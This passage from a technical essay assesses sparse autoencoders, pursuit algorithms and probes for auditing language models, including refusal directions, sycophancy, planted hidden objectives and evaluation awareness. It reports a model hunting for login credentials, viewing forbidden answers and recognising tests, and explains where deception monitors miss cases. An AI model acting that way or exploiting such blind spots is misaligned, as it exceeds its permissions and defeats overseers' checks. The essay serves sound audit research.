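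DeepMind's version of gradient pursuit also forbids negative coefficients. Given a vector equal to minus one unit of feature 14004, it could pick 0.82 units of feature 3517, leaving a squared error of only 0.33. If negative coefficients were allowed, it would return minus one unit of feature 14004, with no error. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding both sets of prompts and subtracting the codes, much as DeepMind did for weddings. DeepMind's reconstructed vector was notably worse than the original at medium strengths and slightly better at low and high strengths.

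Gradient pursuit has had one encouraging result, on refusal in the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3 Mini. Researchers started from a direction whose removal makes the model stop refusing harmful requests. Limited to two latents, gradient pursuit selected one that fired most strongly on obscene text and another that fired mostly on apologies. Removing the direction built from these two latents suppressed refusals better than removing the original direction, and the model's exam scores did not fall.

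FISTA, which is not greedy, found the same two latents. So did the SAE encoder, when the researchers took the difference between its average codes for harmful and harmless prompts. A learned encoder, a greedy method and a non-greedy method rarely agree on a safety-relevant direction. But all three used the same dictionary, and using more or fewer latents made the results worse. The test also had only 100 samples, and the original direction came indirectly from the model's weights, so it may have been easy to beat.

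The same researchers had less success with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Gradient pursuit returned one latent for answers, including some wrong ones; one that seemed to respond to repeated phrases; and one for text that follows a multiple-choice answer. None of these obviously represents sycophancy, and the reconstructed vector steered less effectively than the original. On two Gemma models, no small set of latents reproduced the vector's effect.

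The repeated-phrase latent fired most strongly on the correct option in 56.1% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which the model scores 68.8%. On TruthfulQA, another set of questions, the latents from the sycophancy vector were much weaker at picking out correct answers. From the MMLU result alone, an auditor might have called the repeated-phrase latent a truth latent.

### Latents against plain probes

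If auditors know what they are looking for and have labeled examples, they can train a linear probe directly on the activations. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well such probes and SAE latents detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

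They scored each detector by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single latent could not fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 latents fitted it but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

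Some of the relevant information was missing from the SAE's output. On the new prompts, a linear probe trained on SAE reconstructions had an AUC 0.048 lower than one trained on the original activations. The dictionary may have lacked the necessary atoms, or the encoder may have failed to select them. Running a pursuit on the same dictionary would help distinguish these explanations, but Smith and colleagues tested only the encoder. They also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect sparse code would need many latents to detect it.

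*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports a broader comparison on 113 labeled datasets. It simulates a practitioner who tries five kinds of ordinary classifier and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score, although the practitioner chose them for 14 datasets. SAE probes also gave no overall benefit when training examples were few, unbalanced or mislabeled.

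SAE probes' share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6% when they could use every token of a prompt instead of only the last one. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes also had a good way to combine tokens.

These studies give no direct evidence about pursuit. In the closest tests, which trained probes on Gemma-2-2B, MP-SAEs did worse than one-pass SAEs, and complete FISTA codes did about as well as the raw activations. A pursuit is therefore unlikely to replace a good probe for a concept that auditors can label. Dictionaries are more useful for suggesting problems that nobody thought to label. For example, Smith and colleagues found from a question-mark latent that, among their training prompts, only the harmless ones contained questions, which would have given any probe an easy shortcut.

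### Hidden objectives and release audits

Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) studied whether auditors could uncover an objective that developers had hidden in a model. The tools in this work included SAEs, behavioral tests and searches of the training data. Smith and colleagues mention the work as a reason to keep SAEs for investigating unexplained behavior.

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, planted three objectives in a Mistral model and a Qwen model: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's epicycles and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They reconstructed each model's activations using a dictionary trained on four other models, then trained a separate BatchTopK SAE on what the dictionary could not reconstruct.

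The planted objective was the top-ranked latent in all six runs, with three seeds for each of two models. On Mistral, neither an ordinary SAE nor a crosscoder (a dictionary shared between two models) found it. Intervening on the leftover part reduced the planted behavior to zero.

This procedure resembles greedy pursuit with whole dictionaries, because it subtracts what the models have in common before looking for what is unusual, though each code still comes from a one-pass encoder. The test suited the method because the other models certainly lacked the planted objectives. Bad behavior shared by all the models would probably not stand out in what remains after the subtraction.

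Anthropic uses learned methods in its release audits. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes SAE latents, vectors from contrasting prompts and an "activation verbalizer". According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the card, the SAE covered one layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The verbalizer is a language model that turns an activation into a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained it together with a second model that rebuilds the activation from the description, as reported in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Anthropic also used the verbalizer in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

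*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how, for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each audit transcript and a judge score the findings. None of these methods is a greedy sparse coding algorithm.

Interpretability teams are also giving less priority to complete decompositions. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift by Anthropic's team toward monitoring models and investigating particular incidents. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind goes further in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He reports that in a study of models that recognize when they are being tested, the method that worked was subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another.

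### Claims that a feature was present

A latent in a one-pass encoder may fire only because of interference from other features. Selection by a greedy pursuit is better evidence that the feature is present, at least when the interference would come from features already picked. But neither firing nor selection shows that the latent's label is correct.

A latent's name can be badly wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated Italian places from others with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another latent identified headlines from the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.782, although it responds to strings of numbers. Running a pursuit with the same dictionary would not correct either name.

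Labeled test cases are the basic check, and they must include many ordinary cases because even a small false alarm rate matters when the feature is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain deception. A latent that fires on 80% of the deceptive transcripts and 1% of the others will flag 80 deceptive transcripts and 999 others, so only about 7% of the flagged transcripts are deceptive.

A stricter check is to change one property of the input and see whether the matching latents respond. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, made pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly. They then tested whether the latents matched to that attribute turned on and off with it. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the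 changes, so good agreement with labels did not guarantee reliable responses.

They also let several latents stand for one concept, which helps when a dictionary has split that concept. They chose these latents with a version of matching pursuit that works on records of when each latent fired, not on activations. Auditors of a language model could do the same with pairs of transcripts, for instance pairs in which one transcript has a false statement and the other has a true one of similar length and style.

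### Claims that a feature was absent

The Mythos Preview card cites the absence of concerning features as evidence that an early version of the model saw forbidden information by accident. The model had been told not to read certain database records that held the answer to its task, but it wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer anyway. Anthropic reports that "no concerning features were active" when the model wrote the search. Latents associated with cheating fired after the answer appeared.

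That inference is only as reliable as the latents' recall. For example, a "deception" latent might fire on 80% of 1,000 labeled cases, made up of 800 false statements and 200 misleading omissions. The overall figure doesn't show which 200 cases the latent misses.

| Kind of case | Labeled cases | Misses if spread evenly | Misses if concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 800 | 160 | 0 |
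| Omissions | 200 | 40 | 200 |

Suppose a model deceives users by omission in ten transcripts. If the latent's misses are independent and spread evenly across types of deception, the chance that it fails to activate on all ten is about one in ten million. But if the misses are concentrated in omissions, it will fail to activate on all ten, and the auditor would wrongly clear the model.

Misses in real SAEs can be concentrated in particular kinds of input. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a latent that detects the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance, and the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. Feature absorption also produces concentrated misses, and feature combinations absent from the training data can too.

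Recall should therefore be measured separately for each kind of case, such as each language, topic and form of deception. Each kind needs many examples. If a latent fires on all 30 test cases of one kind, its true miss rate for that kind could still be nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss.

A pursuit can also give a feature a zero coefficient because it reached its step limit, or because it chose an atom that mixes several features instead of the feature's own atom. Auditors can test for the first cause by allowing more steps. They can test for the second by forcing the pursuit to start with the feature's own atom and comparing the final error with that of the original run.

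In the earlier near-tie example, the pursuit rebuilt the activation (0.92, 0.38) exactly from e₁ and e₂. If it is forced to start with u, it takes 0.92 of u and then 0.38 of v, and again leaves no error. Both codes fit the activation equally well, so the zero for u in the first code is not evidence that u was absent. If forcing an atom in makes the error much larger, the claim that its feature is absent is stronger, as long as the atom really represents that feature.

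### Claims that a feature caused the behavior

Neither kind of code shows by itself whether a feature causes a behavior. Researchers have to change the activation and observe what the model does, and the result can depend on how much they change it. In one transcript, Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's system files for login credentials. Anthropic found that reducing the latent for "unsafe and risky code" made the model do its task by ordinary means. Increasing it moderately also reduced the credential search, because the model refused more often.

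Anthropic's explanation is that the latent represents both the risky action and its badness, and that at high strength the badness triggers refusal. In other settings, moderate increases made the bad action more common before larger ones led mostly to refusals. A test at a single strength could therefore give the wrong sign for the latent's effect, so auditors should try several strengths in both directions.

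Overlapping atoms can also make a false latent appear causal. For example, with the earlier atoms d₁ = (1, 0, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0), an activation may be exactly d₁. A simple encoder also outputs 0.8 units of d₂, even though d₂ is absent. If an auditor subtracts those 0.8 units, the activation becomes (0.36, −0.48, 0). Its component along d₁ falls from 1 to 0.36, so any behavior that depends on d₁ will probably change, and the auditor may attribute the change to d₂.

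One control is to subtract only the part of d₂ perpendicular to d₁, which leaves the component along d₁ at 1. If the behavior no longer changes, the first result came from the overlap. Chanin and colleagues used a similar control when they removed the letter probe's direction from the "short" latent before testing it.

A pursuit would have avoided the false latent in this example, but it can get feature strengths wrong. Matching pursuit without a refit assigned a coefficient of 1.79 to a feature whose true strength was 1, so subtracting that amount would remove too much. Auditors should refit pursuit coefficients before using them in interventions.

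Finding a feature active near a decision also doesn't show how much it affected that decision. The judge for Claude Mythos 5.2 gave a high score when the internal evidence connected test awareness to a concrete choice, which happened in 43% of audit transcripts. cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior. Anthropic had suppressed the relevant directions in an earlier version of Mythos Preview and found modest increases in some kinds of misbehavior, including cooperation with misuse.

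Causal results may not carry over to later versions of a model. Anthropic found that the effects of individual latents often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Auditors therefore need to repeat the interventions on the released version.

### Features that the model may not use

Trenton Bricken's group chose sparse autoencoders in 2023 partly because it worried that stronger methods would find features the network itself doesn't use. Google DeepMind summarizes the reasoning as being that a network is unlikely to run an iterative solver to read its own activations.

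In the earlier example with four atoms in three dimensions, matching pursuit correctly found half a unit of d₃ next to a full unit of d₁, but no detector with a single projection and a fixed threshold could find d₃ at every strength. A neuron in the model's next layer is roughly such a detector, so the half unit of d₃ could be present in the activation without that neuron being able to respond to it.

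O'Neill and colleagues reply that limiting encoders to one simple step is too restrictive, because activations result from many rounds of computation. They add that their hidden-layer encoder produced latents that were easier to explain than an ordinary SAE's. The first point is reasonable but incomplete, because the objection is about how later layers read an activation, not how earlier layers produced it. Several later layers together can compute things that one layer can't, so the objection is weaker in the middle of a model than near its end.

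Showing that a latent is easy to explain doesn't answer the objection that it may have no effect on the model's output. The latent could, for example, record a detail of the prompt that the model never uses.

Interventions are better evidence. On Gemma-2-2B, interventions on BeFOND's latents were more selective than those on the latents of one-pass SAEs. That result would be surprising if iterative methods mostly found features that the model ignores. But BeFOND is not greedy, and two standard intervention tests were too slow to run on MP-SAEs, so there is much less evidence for greedy methods.

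A more direct test would use a single dictionary and find activations where a pursuit picks a latent that the encoder doesn't. Researchers would subtract that latent's contribution and compare the effect with that of equally large changes along other atoms. If the pursuit's extra latents had no more effect than these controls, Bricken's group would have been right to worry about them. None of the studies above made this comparison.

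How much the objection matters depends on what the auditor claims. An auditor who wants to detect dangerous prompts can use any information in the activations, whether or not the model uses it, but one who says that the model acted on a deceptive plan needs evidence that the model used the feature.

### Claims that another auditor would find the same

An auditor who trains a new dictionary may get different codes. In the rerun tests on real activations, codes from greedy pursuit changed more than codes from learned encoders. A claim that depends on a single pursuit coefficient therefore especially needs to be checked with a dictionary trained from a second seed.

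The second run should repeat the whole procedure, including how the auditor chose and named the latent. Otherwise the auditor may search the new dictionary until something fits. In a test of this kind on Wu and Che's planted objectives, the right latent ranked first with every seed.

Wu and Che's method also found unusual political material in Qwen, including justifications for emergency powers and for suspending news media. They describe this finding as relative to their four reference models, so an auditor using different models might not find the same thing.

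When an encoder and a pursuit share a dictionary, their agreement is useful, but it can't reveal a fault in that dictionary. In the earlier example of a wrong dictionary, a good encoder and a pursuit would return the same wrong code. Methods that don't use the dictionary provide a more independent check.

Anthropic compared two such methods, a probe built from contrasting prompts and the activation verbalizer, when it looked for signs that Mythos Preview recognized a test without saying so. Their results were only weakly correlated, so Anthropic presented examples that both flagged.

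Some of that agreement will be due to chance. The probe flagged the top 5% of its activations, and about 7.6% of audit turns showed test awareness in some form, usually unspoken. If the two measures were unrelated, they would still overlap on about 0.4% of turns. To show that the methods support each other, an auditor should report how much more often they agree than they would by chance.

### Speed, and pursuit as a second opinion

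Whether pursuit is fast enough depends on how much text the audit covers. At the speeds Mendoza-Smith measured on one GPU with 16,384 atoms, the times would be as follows.

| Tokens | Trained encoder | Orthogonal matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 6 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 1 billion | 9 minutes | 21 hours |
| 1 trillion | 6 days | 2.4 years |

Pursuit is therefore practical for an audit of several million tokens. If the time grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary, pursuit with a million atoms would take about 64 times as long, and 10 million tokens would take more than half a day. According to *Section 4b* of the unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts during training and checked them automatically with SAE latents for concepts such as deception. A one-pass encoder suits such continuous monitoring much better than pursuit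 does.

An auditor can combine the two methods by screening every transcript with the encoder and running a pursuit only on those it flags. Suppose that in the earlier example of 100,000 transcripts, the pursuit confirms 90% of the correct flags and 20% of the false ones. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for a safety-relevant latent. The list would shrink from 1,079 transcripts to 272, of which 72 contain deception. The share of correct flags would rise from 7% to 26%, but the auditor would miss 8 real cases that the encoder had flagged.

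How much a pursuit helps depends on why the false alarms occurred. It can remove those caused by interference between overlapping atoms. If the atom itself represents both deception and something harmless, such as fiction or role-play, the pursuit will probably keep the false alarms.

Running the pursuit on flagged transcripts also can't recover the 20 deceptive ones that the encoder missed. They are among nearly 99,000 others, and a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one of them only about a fifth of the time. It makes more sense to run the pursuit on transcripts that a linear probe or a behavioral monitor flagged but the latent did not, and on labeled cases of the kinds the latent is known to miss.
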